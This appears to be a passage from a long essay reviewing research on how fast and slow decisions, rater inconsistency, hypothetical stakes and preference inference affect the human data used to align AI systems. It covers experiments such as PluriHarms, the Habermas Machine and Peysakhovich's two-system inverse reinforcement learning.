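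People might have stuck to their first answers just to look consistent. To check this, the researchers had other people answer only once, without a deadline. These single answers were about as selfish as the final answers of people who had answered twice. But the comparison could hardly have detected the problem in the dictator game, where about 52% of first answers and about 50% of final answers were selfish. The final figure would have been nearly the same if everyone had repeated their first answer.

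*Please Take a Minute* (Kessler, Kivimaki and colleagues, 2023) has a more convincing design on this point because it gave players a financial incentive to answer at once and to switch as soon as they preferred something else. Players had 60 seconds for each decision and could change their answer at any time. The computer later picked one of the 60 seconds at random and paid out whatever answer the player had on record at that moment, or nothing if she hadn't yet answered. Players gave their first answers after about five seconds, and those who switched settled on their last after about 25.

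In any one game, between 15% and 23% of players changed their answer, which is close to what Bago and colleagues found. About two thirds changed at least one answer over ten games of the same kind, so a record of a single decision would make people look more settled than they are.

The direction of the changes depended on how much the other person would gain. Players could give up $1 so that another person received between nothing and $10. In the prisoner's dilemma, players with more time to think became less generous on average when the other person would get $2 or less, and more generous when the amount was $5 or $10. Studies in this literature usually double the amount given, so a researcher who tested only that rate would conclude that thinking makes people selfish. Choices that become less random over time could produce some of this pattern without any change in preferences, because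 randomness keeps early answers closer to 50%. Kessler and colleagues ran several control treatments and concluded that the players' preferences had changed.

Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, asked 1,500 people to choose between equal payments, such as 10 each, and unequal ones, some of which had a larger total, such as 8 for the player and 16 for someone else. One group had to choose within seven seconds, and another had to wait seven seconds before choosing. The group with the time limit favoured equality more and the larger total less. Most of the difference came from women, but the researchers had not planned to compare women and men, so that result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

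### Children

If the first response is a habit that people learn, it might change as they grow up. Margoni, Nava and colleagues (2026), in *Stable intuition and the rise of deliberative prosociality in childhood*, tested 537 Italian-speaking children aged 3 to 10. Half had to answer within ten seconds, and half had to wait ten seconds before answering. The children played a public goods game with candies, a dictator game, an ultimatum game, and a game in which lying earned them more, and they judged two moral dilemmas. About 95% of the hurried children answered in time, and the analysis included those who didn't, so there is no concern about selection bias from excluding slow responders.

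The researchers combined the answers into a few general traits. One of them, which they called prosociality, covered contributing, donating, telling the truth and accepting low offers. At age 3, hurried children scored 0.66 points higher on it than children who had to wait (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.97). The gap shrank by about 0.11 points a year because the slow answers became more prosocial with age, while the fast answers showed no clear change. By ages 9 to 10, the researchers found no difference.

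This result fits the nativist view that a generous first response appears early and lasts. It also fits the view that generosity is a learned habit, because a three-year-old has had plenty of time to learn it from a family that mostly looks after her. Margoni and colleagues accept that their design can't tell the two explanations apart. The result fits the self-control account less well, since on that account the youngest children, who have the least self-control, should have been selfish when they had to answer fast.

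The evidence on cooperation is weaker than the combined score suggests. The largest difference at age 3 was in honesty. In the public goods game, the estimated effect was only just significant after correction for multiple hypothesis testing, and its ordinary confidence interval included zero. The dictator game showed no reliable effect. Counting acceptance of low offers as prosocial is also debatable. Bago and colleagues counted rejecting them as prosocial because it punishes selfishness.

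It is also unclear why the slow answers changed with age. Older children may think more about fairness, or more about how they appear to others, since an experimenter sat with them and wrote down their answers. The study had no group that could answer at its own pace, and it compared children of different ages instead of following the same children as they grew. Still, it is a useful counterexample to the idea that reflection has a fixed effect on generosity, because waiting went with less prosocial answers in the youngest children but made no detectable difference in children a few years older.

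### What a deadline adds to a data set

If Chen and Krajbich are right, a developer who collects choices from many people under a single short deadline, perhaps by recruiting raters online, will get an average that depends heavily on who signed up. Suppose generous people start 0.4 towards giving and have a weak drift of 0.1 in the same direction, while selfish people have the same values in the opposite direction. With boundaries at 0.5, the generous people give 91% of the time and the selfish people 9%. With boundaries at 1.5, the figures are 70% and 30%.

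In an evenly divided group, half of all choices are generous at either speed. If 60% of the group are generous people, the shorter deadline raises the share of generous choices from 54% to 58%. If only 40% are, it lowers the share from 46% to 42%. A developer who saw the rise might conclude that people are generous by instinct, and another who recruited elsewhere and saw the fall might conclude the opposite, even though only the mix of people differed.

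The simple model without a head start predicts the opposite, because in that model a deadline only adds noise. The developer can't correct for the deadline without knowing which effect is occurring, and one choice per person isn't enough to tell. Several choices from each person at both speeds would be enough, because they show whether hurrying makes that person's choices more extreme or more even.

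The experiments on attention suggest another problem with choices made under a deadline, which may partly depend on what was on the screen first. None of the experiments had raters compare an AI system's answers, but the problem could easily be worse for those raters, because two long answers take far longer to read than two dollar amounts. A rater who runs out of time might pick the answer she read first because she knows little about the other. Developers can shuffle the order so that neither answer benefits overall, but they still won't know what the rater would have thought of the answer she didn't finish.

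Discarding every choice made without full information is also risky. If people who check what others will get are also more generous, the remaining choices will overstate generosity, just as excluding late players did in the time-limit experiments. Allowing more time from the start is probably better. In the 2025 experiment, players with a ten-second limit could not answer in the first 1.5 seconds. They took only about 2.2 seconds on average, yet they saw both amounts in at least 94% of their choices.

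## Stated judgments as data

A hurried choice can leave out much of what a person knows and cares about, so a developer might prefer to ask people what they think is right and give them time to answer. Much of the data used to build AI systems already consists of such statements, including raters' picks and written principles. But people tend to answer questions even when they have no opinion. They may also form a preference on the spot, give the answer that makes them look good, or explain a choice with reasons they thought of afterwards.

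### Answers with no opinion behind them

Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people answered the same political question almost at random when surveyors repeated it months later. People with no opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding "I don't know" as an option sharply changes the pattern of answers.

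A constructed preference is one that a person builds from whatever the question brings to mind, because she cares about the things at stake but has never weighed them against each other. This is why people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" than when they read "10% mortality rate". Her answer reflects something of what she values, but it might change with the wording.

The harm non-attitudes do to a reward model depends on whether they are random. Suppose 60% of raters have an opinion about two answers, and 80% of those prefer answer A. If the other 40% pick at random, A wins 68% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula puts it 0.75 points ahead, instead of the 1.39 it would lead by among raters with an opinion. The reward model understates the preference but ranks the answers correctly. If the raters without an opinion always pick the longer answer, and B is longer,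 A wins only 48% and B gets the higher score. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not correct this.

Ghafouri and his co-authors looked for inconsistent ratings in two public data sets. In PRISM, people scored AI systems' answers, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful prompts were, both on 100-point scales. The researchers searched for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

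In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the person had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One annotator scored a routine chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These labels depend partly on their own judgment, since they identified non-attitudes by whether the content gave anyone a reason to prefer anything. The high share of non-attitudes may therefore reflect how many greetings people had to rate more than how often they lack opinions on serious questions.

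PluriHarms tested the effect of wording with three pairs of prompts, each containing the same request phrased in two ways. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of the prompts. Inconsistent annotators were also more lenient, so their errors did not cancel out. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average.

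Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable answers bias the labels towards permissiveness. The pattern could also come from how people use the scale. An annotator who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, while one who tries to make fine distinctions will sometimes be 15 points off. Removing the second annotator would make the labels stricter without making them more thoughtful, much as excluding late players from the time-limit experiments changed the average without showing any effect of time. The researchers say they don't yet know whether such filtering produces better reward models. They also found no simple way to screen out inconsistent people in advance, because personal characteristics explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

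People can explain choices they never made, so asking annotators to explain their picks may not solve the problem. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI answers, and in 200 trials the researchers secretly swapped the answer a person had picked for the one she had rejected. People missed some of the swaps. In some of those cases, their reasons still fitted their original pick, so they had kept some trace of it. But someone who misses the swap and defends the answer she rejected can't be reporting why she chose it. A reward model trained on the swapped choice and her explanation would learn the wrong preference, along with a plausible reason for it.

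### Imagined money and real money

People can easily look generous when they only imagine giving money away, because it costs them nothing. In *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) had 1,195 people in the United Kingdom divide £1 with a stranger online. Some played for real money, some had a one-in-ten chance of being paid, and some read that the payments were hypothetical.

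All three groups gave about 42% on average, but the hypothetical choices were more alike. Equal or nearly equal splits were roughly 6 to 10 percentage points more common than among people playing for money, and slightly fewer people gave everything away.

The averages did differ when the researchers raised the sum to £5 in a second experiment with 308 people. Those who played for real money gave 31.4%, compared with 41.1% for those who played for hypothetical money and 42.4% for those who had a one-in-ten chance of being paid. So the first result may simply mean that £1 is too little for people to care about.

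Other work also suggests that hypothetical answers are closer to a norm of equality, which does not always mean more generous. According to *Imagine being a nice guy*, small real payments made equal splits less common and both spiteful and generous choices more common. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* reports that people overstated what they would give in a dictator game but understated how generous they would be in another game. Such answers would mislead a developer who wants to predict behaviour. They might be more useful than real choices for learning what people regard as fair, although they hide some of the differences between people.

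It is also hard to know what question people think they are answering. Brañas-Garza and colleagues gave another 299 people one of three descriptions of the same £5 game, then asked how likely it was that anyone would receive real money.

| Description of the payment | Average estimate that money was real | Certain that it was not | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Imagine" dividing the money | 40% | 10% | £1.82 |
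| Payments are "hypothetical" | 30% | Under 30% | £1.64 |
| The money "is not real" | 10% | 70% | £2.03 |

People gave more when told plainly that the money was not real than when told it was hypothetical. But the £1.64 is also well below the £2.05 the hypothetical group gave in the earlier £5 experiment, and not far above the £1.57 people gave with real money. Perhaps the question about payment made people think harder about money. The size of the gap between real and hypothetical giving is uncertain.

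Hypothetical games can mislead in experiments on time pressure even if they produce the same average contribution as games with real money. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (2026) makes the general point that when an experiment measures a treatment effect, real stakes matter if they change that effect, whatever they do to the average. Suppose hurried players contribute 50% and delayed players 40% with real money, while both groups contribute 45% with imaginary money. The average is 45% either way, but time pressure has an effect only when the money is real.

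### The same question on another day

If a stated judgment reflects a settled view, the person should give the same judgment a week later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as the years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and how many elderly relatives depended on them. People answered 60 of these questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. The researchers analysed answers from 52 people in the larger of their two studies.

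People gave their own most common answer more than 99% of the time on the three easy questions and 86 to 88% of the time on the three hard ones. In 20 coin tosses, the more common result comes up about 59% of the time on average, so most of these answers were far from random. Still, only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time a question was repeated. Slips of the hand are unlikely to explain the changes, because people could correct an answer immediately and did so in fewer than 2% of cases.

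The researchers used each person's answers to all the questions to estimate how much priority that person gave each patient. People changed their answers most often when the two priorities were close. They also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, with a median of eight seconds compared with six. The drift-diffusion model predicts both patterns for options that are nearly tied. A changed answer may therefore mean only that the person finds the two patients about equally deserving. A survey that asks each question once would record a clear preference instead.

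Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Answers changed about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the question. These changes limited what an AI model could learn. When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group with the least stable answers than for the group with the most stable ones.

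Some people relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They might have grown tired and started taking shortcuts, in which case a developer should trust their early answers. Or practice might have helped them work out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues point out that a record of choices can't show which happened, and recommend also asking people for their reasons. That seems sensible, as long as nobody takes the reasons at face value.

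People had no time limit, but none of these judgments was especially slow. The typical kidney answer took well under ten seconds, about as long as a hurried contribution in a public goods game.

### Describing a preference or demonstrating it

A written instruction takes more effort than a pick between two options, but it can cover cases that have not come up yet. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared such instructions with past choices as guides for an AI system. In the study, 267 people in the United States chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote an instruction for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. Participants could look at their 13 choices while they wrote, and had to spend at least 60 seconds on the page. Afterwards, they made their own choices from 13 new but similar pairs. Their bonus could depend on their own choices or on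 the agent's, so they had a reason to take both tasks seriously.

The researchers gave the person's past choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, and only the written instruction to another copy. They then counted how many of the person's new choices each copy predicted correctly.

| Information given to the AI agent | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
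| The person's own instruction | 71% |
| An instruction that an AI model wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 past choices | 74% |

The gap between 71% and 74% is statistically reliable but small, and much of the accuracy came from some lotteries being plainly better than others. Two past choices were enough to match the written instruction if they came from the less obvious questions.

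Most of the difference seems to come from how people write. Instructions that an AI model wrote from the same 13 choices did about as well as the choices themselves. They were also longer, averaging about 1,500 characters, compared with 239 for the ones people wrote.

Choices had the largest advantage over instructions among people whose preferences don't fit the standard economic theory of risk. For example, someone might prefer $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40, but a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair of options is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under the theory her preference should stay the same. Ellis and Huang suggest that preferences like hers are harder to put into words. Among people who showed none of these patterns, instructions did about as well as choices.

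People couldn't tell which source served them better. Past choices gave better predictions for 46%, the instruction did for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When people had to entrust their decisions to one of the two agents, 56% of those for whom the choice mattered picked the better one, which is not reliably more than chance. Most of them picked the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong.

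The researchers also gave a single agent both the choices and the instruction. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instruction 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed it 49% of the time. If a person provides both and they conflict, the model's training therefore determines how the agent resolves the conflict, probably without the person knowing.

The experiment is a limited guide to moral judgments. A choice between lotteries affects nobody else, so people have little reason to make themselves look good. The choices had no time limit, so the experiment didn't test whether hurried choices would have done as well. The measure of success also favours choices over written instructions, because it counts whatever the person chose later as correct. Suppose someone writes "take the lottery with the better average" and then can't resist a big prize. The experiment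 counts the instruction as a failure, though that person might call the later choice a mistake. Ellis and Huang accept that when temptation or the wish to look good makes people say one thing and do another, it may be unclear which reflects their true preference.

### More time and other people

Longer thought did not obviously make the kidney judgments more stable. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, answers were 93.1% stable overall and 92.1% stable among those that took at least nine seconds. People spent longer on the harder questions, so the comparison can't show that thinking is useless, but it doesn't support the idea that quick answers were less reliable. Experiments that impose a time limit or a wait avoid this problem. A large one by Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues found no effect on judgments about killing one person to save others.

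Time may matter more when it brings new information. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation straight away, and again once they seem to have acted on it, for instance when a booking confirmation arrives. Over two weeks, eight people gave 71 of these second ratings. They mostly lowered their trust in the answers, often after checking other sources. With so few people this is only suggestive, but it fits a common worry that raters in RLHF reward answers for sounding right before anyone has tried to use them.

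Discussion seems to move opinions more than private thought does. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people gave their views on policies on a seven-point scale before and after a private stage, and again after a group discussion. In the control group, opinions moved by an average of 0.24 points during the private stage and 0.70 during the discussion. In the group that an AI system guided through private reflection, they moved by 0.42 and 0.55. The researchers acknowledge that the extra movement in private could mean that people weighed the issue more carefully or that the AI system steered them.

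The largest experiments on AI and group judgment come from Google DeepMind. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. About five people each privately write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many group statements, and a reward model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank them. A simulated election based on these predicted rankings selects the leading statements. The participants then rank those statements themselves and criticise the winner, and the system revises it.

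More than 5,700 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups also rose by about eight points on average. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

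Time and exposure to other people's opinions were not enough to produce this effect. In a comparison set of 75 groups, people rated one another's paragraphs without a mediator, and agreement stayed the same. Some people may still have changed their opinions, since changes in opposite directions would cancel out in this measure.

Agreement is weak evidence that a judgment has improved. Majorities grew more often than minorities did, and Tessler and colleagues had trained the machine to write statements that people would endorse. The machine cannot check facts, so a group with mistaken beliefs could converge on a mistaken statement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement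 fairly. They also found that the first statements weighted minority opinions in proportion to the minority's size, and that after criticism the minority's weight rose from 29% to 36%.

The result also depends on how the system counts votes. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that designers could choose a rule that gives minorities more influence. Work on an earlier version of the system compared rules that weighted everyone equally with one that considered only the person who disagreed most. By choosing different rules, two developers could get different "considered" judgments from the same paragraphs, just as pooling raters in different proportions gives different reward models.

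Some of the shifts were large and in the same direction across groups. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements from the machine had caused these shifts. But they measured opinions right after each session, so it isn't clear how many people would have given the same answer a few weeks later.

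## Inferring goals from a person with a fast and a slow system

Most algorithms that infer goals from behaviour assume that a person has one stable set of goals and pursues it sensibly, apart from random slips. As data accumulate, random slips tend to cancel out, but a systematic bias remains, and the algorithm becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An algorithm could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

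### Peysakhovich's two systems

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, replaces the single goal with two. A fast system assigns each action a the reward r₁(a), and a slow system assigns it r₂(a). The fast system's favourite action is a*. The slow system makes the final choice, but overriding the favourite takes effort, so the person picks the action that maximises

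r₂(a) − ψ(r₁(a*) − r₁(a))

The bracket measures how much worse the action is than a* by the fast system's standard, and ψ (psi) sets how heavily each unit of that loss counts against the action. The person does what the slow system favours if ψ is zero, and what the fast system favours if ψ is very large. Peysakhovich adds that words such as "desires" are only an aid to intuition here, and don't mean that two little people are fighting inside the head.

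In one example, a person on a diet chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. The fast system assigns the donut a value of 1 and the kale 0, while the slow system assigns the donut −1 and the kale 1. Choosing the donut needs no override of the fast system, so its total is −1. Choosing the kale does, which subtracts a penalty ψ and makes its total 1 − ψ. The person therefore chooses the kale only if ψ is 2 or less.

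The result changes if the person chooses now but eats tomorrow. Both systems discount later rewards, the fast one more heavily. With the rates Peysakhovich uses in a later simulation, a reward one step away keeps 60% of its value for the fast system and 99% for the slow one. The delay makes the donut less tempting and raises the threshold to 2 × 0.99/0.6, or 3.3. Someone with ψ = 3 will choose a donut for today but kale for tomorrow. A person with one stable goal and a constant discount rate would choose the same food for both days.

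Peysakhovich adapted a standard method of inverse reinforcement learning to recover both sets of rewards from behaviour. The algorithm starts with candidate rewards, works out the plan that a person with those rewards would follow, and calculates how probable each recorded step would be, allowing for some randomness. It then searches for the rewards that make the whole record most probable. The standard method follows the same steps with a single reward function.

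Peysakhovich tested both methods on simulated people walking around a grid that contained one donut and one kale smoothie. People who started far enough from the donut took a roundabout path to the kale that avoided it. Those who started close to the donut ate it. The standard method inferred that they liked donuts, because it could not otherwise account for their choice. An assistant relying on this inference would offer a donut to someone who would otherwise have nothing, leaving that person worse off by the slow system's standard.

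The adapted method correctly found that only the fast system favoured donuts, but this depended on its assumption about how the fast system anticipates the future. A "naive" fast system expects to get its way at the next step, so passing near a donut takes effort the whole time. A "sophisticated" one anticipates being overridden, so the person can walk closer to the donut. When the algorithm assumed a naive fast system but the simulated people had sophisticated ones, it made the same mistake as the standard method. When it assumed a sophisticated system but the people had naive ones, it still put the preferences in the right order.

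The conditions were favourable, since the simulated people followed the model exactly and the algorithm was given their discount rates. The claim that the donut harms them also depends on Peysakhovich's assumption that the slow system holds a person's true goals. If the fast system held them instead, the standard method would be right about the donut.

### Two routes to the same gift

Peysakhovich names cooperation as a subject for future work and suggests that the model could extend the social heuristics hypothesis to more complex settings than Bear and Rand's simple games. Two hypothetical cases show how the model would apply to one choice between giving and keeping.

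| | Fast system: give, keep | Slow system: give, keep | Gives when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, the impulsive giver | 1, 0 | −0.5, 0 | ψ is above 0.5 |
| Case B, the impulsive keeper | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0 | ψ is below 0.5 |

For the impulsive giver, giving requires no override and scores −0.5, while keeping requires one and scores −ψ. She gives if ψ is greater than 0.5. For the impulsive keeper, keeping requires no override and scores 0, while giving requires one and scores 0.5 − ψ.

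An observer who sees one untimed gift can't tell which case it came from. An impulsive giver with ψ = 0.8 and an impulsive keeper with ψ = 0.2 both prefer giving by a margin of 0.3. Repeating the question doesn't help either. If the noise in their choices follows the Bradley-Terry formula, both give 57% of the time.

Changing the time limit distinguishes the impulsive giver from the impulsive keeper, provided that hurrying makes it harder to override the fast system. Suppose ψ is 0.8 for both people under a ten-second limit and 0.2 after an enforced wait. The impulsive giver gives when hurried and keeps her money after the wait, as the social heuristics hypothesis predicts. The impulsive keeper does the reverse, as the self-control account predicts.

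The test needs choices from the same person at both speeds, and the time limit has to move ψ past 0.5. A move from 0.9 to 0.7 changes neither person's preferred option. Hurrying may also make choices noisier, so a person who mostly gives at one speed and mostly keeps at the other is better evidence of two conflicting systems than a person whose rate of giving merely shifts. The average effect in large experiments is near zero, which could be because the two cases balance out, because time limits barely change ψ, or because the two systems usually agree.

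Even a perfect timing test would not show which system holds the person's values. The term ψr₁(a*) is the same for every action, so the formula amounts to choosing the action with the highest

r₂(a) + ψr₁(a)

This sum doesn't identify either reward as the person's own. Someone who gives on impulse might be a warm person who becomes less generous when she calculates, or a self-interested person whose habits cost her money. Both descriptions predict the same choices under every time limit, but an assistant should make it easy for the first person to give on the spot and suggest that the second wait. Peysakhovich assumes an answer, and a later section covers the reasons for and against trusting the slow system.

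### Why behaviour doesn't separate goals from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the same difficulty affects every attempt to infer goals from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives how much she values each action in each situation, and a "planner" p, which contains all her biases and turns R into her behaviour, p(R).

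They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof is one line long, since a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour is enough. An observer who knows nothing about a person's planner therefore can't rule out any goal. Whatever an AI system does on her behalf, there is some goal consistent with her behaviour for which the system's loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

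A natural reply is that the observer should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward function. By this measure, three absurd explanations do very well:

- The person values nothing, and simply behaves as she does.
- She is perfectly rational, and values doing exactly what she does.
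- She is perfectly irrational, hates everything she does, and always picks what she values least.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. The absurd explanations add only a few lines to that program. A realistic one probably adds many more, because it must say how strong each bias is and when it operates. For instance, irrelevant numbers can change what people will pay for goods, and a full explanation would have to say why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are longer than the absurd ones, but they don't prove it.

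The description's length also stays almost the same if we reverse the sign of the goals and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it is given. So we can't even use simplicity to distinguish a player who values giving and acts on it from one who hates giving and always acts against her own wishes.

The theorem allows the observer to know what a person would do in every possible situation, including under every time limit. The timing test for impulsive givers and keepers worked only because it assumed the two-system formula.

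### Replies to the theorem

People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and suggest building a minimal set of them into algorithms, rather than concluding that the task is hopeless. Researchers could ask people for these assumptions directly, but people's views of their own values and rationality vary with their culture and even with the order of the questions.

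Another proposal is to treat biases as behaviour that worked well in some earlier environment, and to infer the goal from that. Bear and Rand's model could support this kind of inference, since it treats a fast gift as a sensible response to a life of repeated dealings. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would be extremely hard in practice, and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as what evolution selects for.

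Looking at how a person reaches a choice could help more. In an example from the same paper, Alice has a strong poker hand, Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. Her call fits two opposite goals. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he will probably win. If Alice were a computer program, her code would show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but for a human, somebody would have to interpret the signals in her brain.

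Response times and eye movements partly show how a person makes a choice. But when a hurried player looks first at her own payment, whoever is inferring her goals still has to decide whether that is a bias or a sign of what she cares about.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) takes a more practical approach, training a neural network on examples of behaviour labelled with the goals behind it, without describing the biases. With enough examples, the method makes the best possible guess at a person's goal, as long as people behave the same way during training and use. It came close to a perfect score on an existing test with suboptimal behaviour, and worked on simulated robot tasks even when the demonstrations were very poor.

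Examples with known goals are hard to find for cooperation. An experimenter can tell a participant which object a robot should pick up, but can't set how much she cares about three strangers. Someone would instead have to label hurried and unhurried gifts as sincere or mistaken, which would require already knowing what the method was meant to infer.

Guessing the biases is risky too. Schwarzer and colleagues summarise a proof by Skalse and Abate that a wrong model of behaviour almost always produces a wrong reward function, and one by Hong and co-workers that in some settings a tiny error in the model can cause an almost unlimited error in the inferred goal. But *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites work by Chan and others in which modelling a person's known, structured irrationality made inference better than it would be for a perfectly rational person.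 This makes sense, because predictable mistakes can reveal what a person was trying to do. The paper also objects to methods that give less weight to every answer in a situation where bias is likely, since some people avoid the bias. Similarly, a developer who discounted every hurried choice would discount the ones that the hurry hadn't affected.

In the most recent theoretical work, *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly picks among options that succeed or fail, while an observer sees only the picks. Suppose the user has a fixed bias that makes her overlook a quarter of her successes. An option that succeeds 80% of the time then seems to her to succeed 60% of the time. Her picks look exactly like those of an unbiased user whose option really does succeed 60% of the time, so the observer can't tell the two users apart, however many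 picks it sees.

If the bias depends on what the user already believes, the observer can detect it by making the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. But the test doesn't work on the user who overlooks successes, because she sees failures as accurately as anyone else.

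A time limit is the same sort of intervention and has the same weakness. It can reveal a conflict only if it changes how strongly each system influences the choice, but it can also change the behaviour that the observer is trying to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann warn about AI systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the sales that people like the products. A donation app could similarly show impulsive givers a countdown and record the extra gifts as evidence of their generosity.

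### What a detour reveals

Evans and colleagues had already shown how much an algorithm can infer about a person's goals once it assumes a particular bias. They used hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But $110 in 31 days, which counts as $3.44, beats $100 in 30 days, which counts as $3.23. A person who plans to wait for the $110 will therefore change her mind after 30 days and take the $100.

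In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. She is naive, because she didn't foresee the temptation. Beth has similar preferences but foresees it, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The algorithm models many possible people, who differ in their preferences, beliefs, discounting, foresight and randomness, and calculates how likely each would be to walk the observed path. The beliefs can be false. For example, Beth may have been heading for a noodle shop on her route without knowing it was closed.

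In one test, the algorithm was given data on a person who ate at the donut shop twice and once took the long way to the café and ate there. It inferred a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, because someone who preferred donuts would have little reason to take the detour. An algorithm without the bias inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the café visit as a random mistake.

Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is hardly distinguishable from an even split and only weakly supports the algorithm. Besides, agreement with human judges would show only that the algorithm shares their assumptions. Evans and colleagues themselves call for some other standard.

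Still, the detour suggests a way to separate impulsive givers from impulsive keepers without timing their decisions. An experimenter could ask each person to give today and, separately, to make a binding pledge to give tomorrow. With Peysakhovich's discount rates, the threshold for ψ rises from 0.5 for today's gift to about 0.83 for tomorrow's. If ψ is 0.6, an impulsive giver gives today but refuses to pledge, while an impulsive keeper keeps her money today but signs the pledge. The pledge has to be binding because otherwise it would be a costless statement of the kind discussed in the previous section.

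### Impulsive use and lasting benefit

Online platforms face the same problem on a large scale, because they record what people click and watch but not whether it benefits them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more chips, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would usually be the right response.

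In their model, a user looks at one item after another. Each item is worth v on average to the slow system until it has had enough, and each costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the slow system still wants more with probability q. With probability p, the item also appeals to the fast system, and the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". A visit then has the following average benefit and length:

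benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the time when the user wants to be there, and the second covers the time when she no longer wants to be there but keeps scrolling. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Length of visit | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
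| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | User stays away | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 9 |

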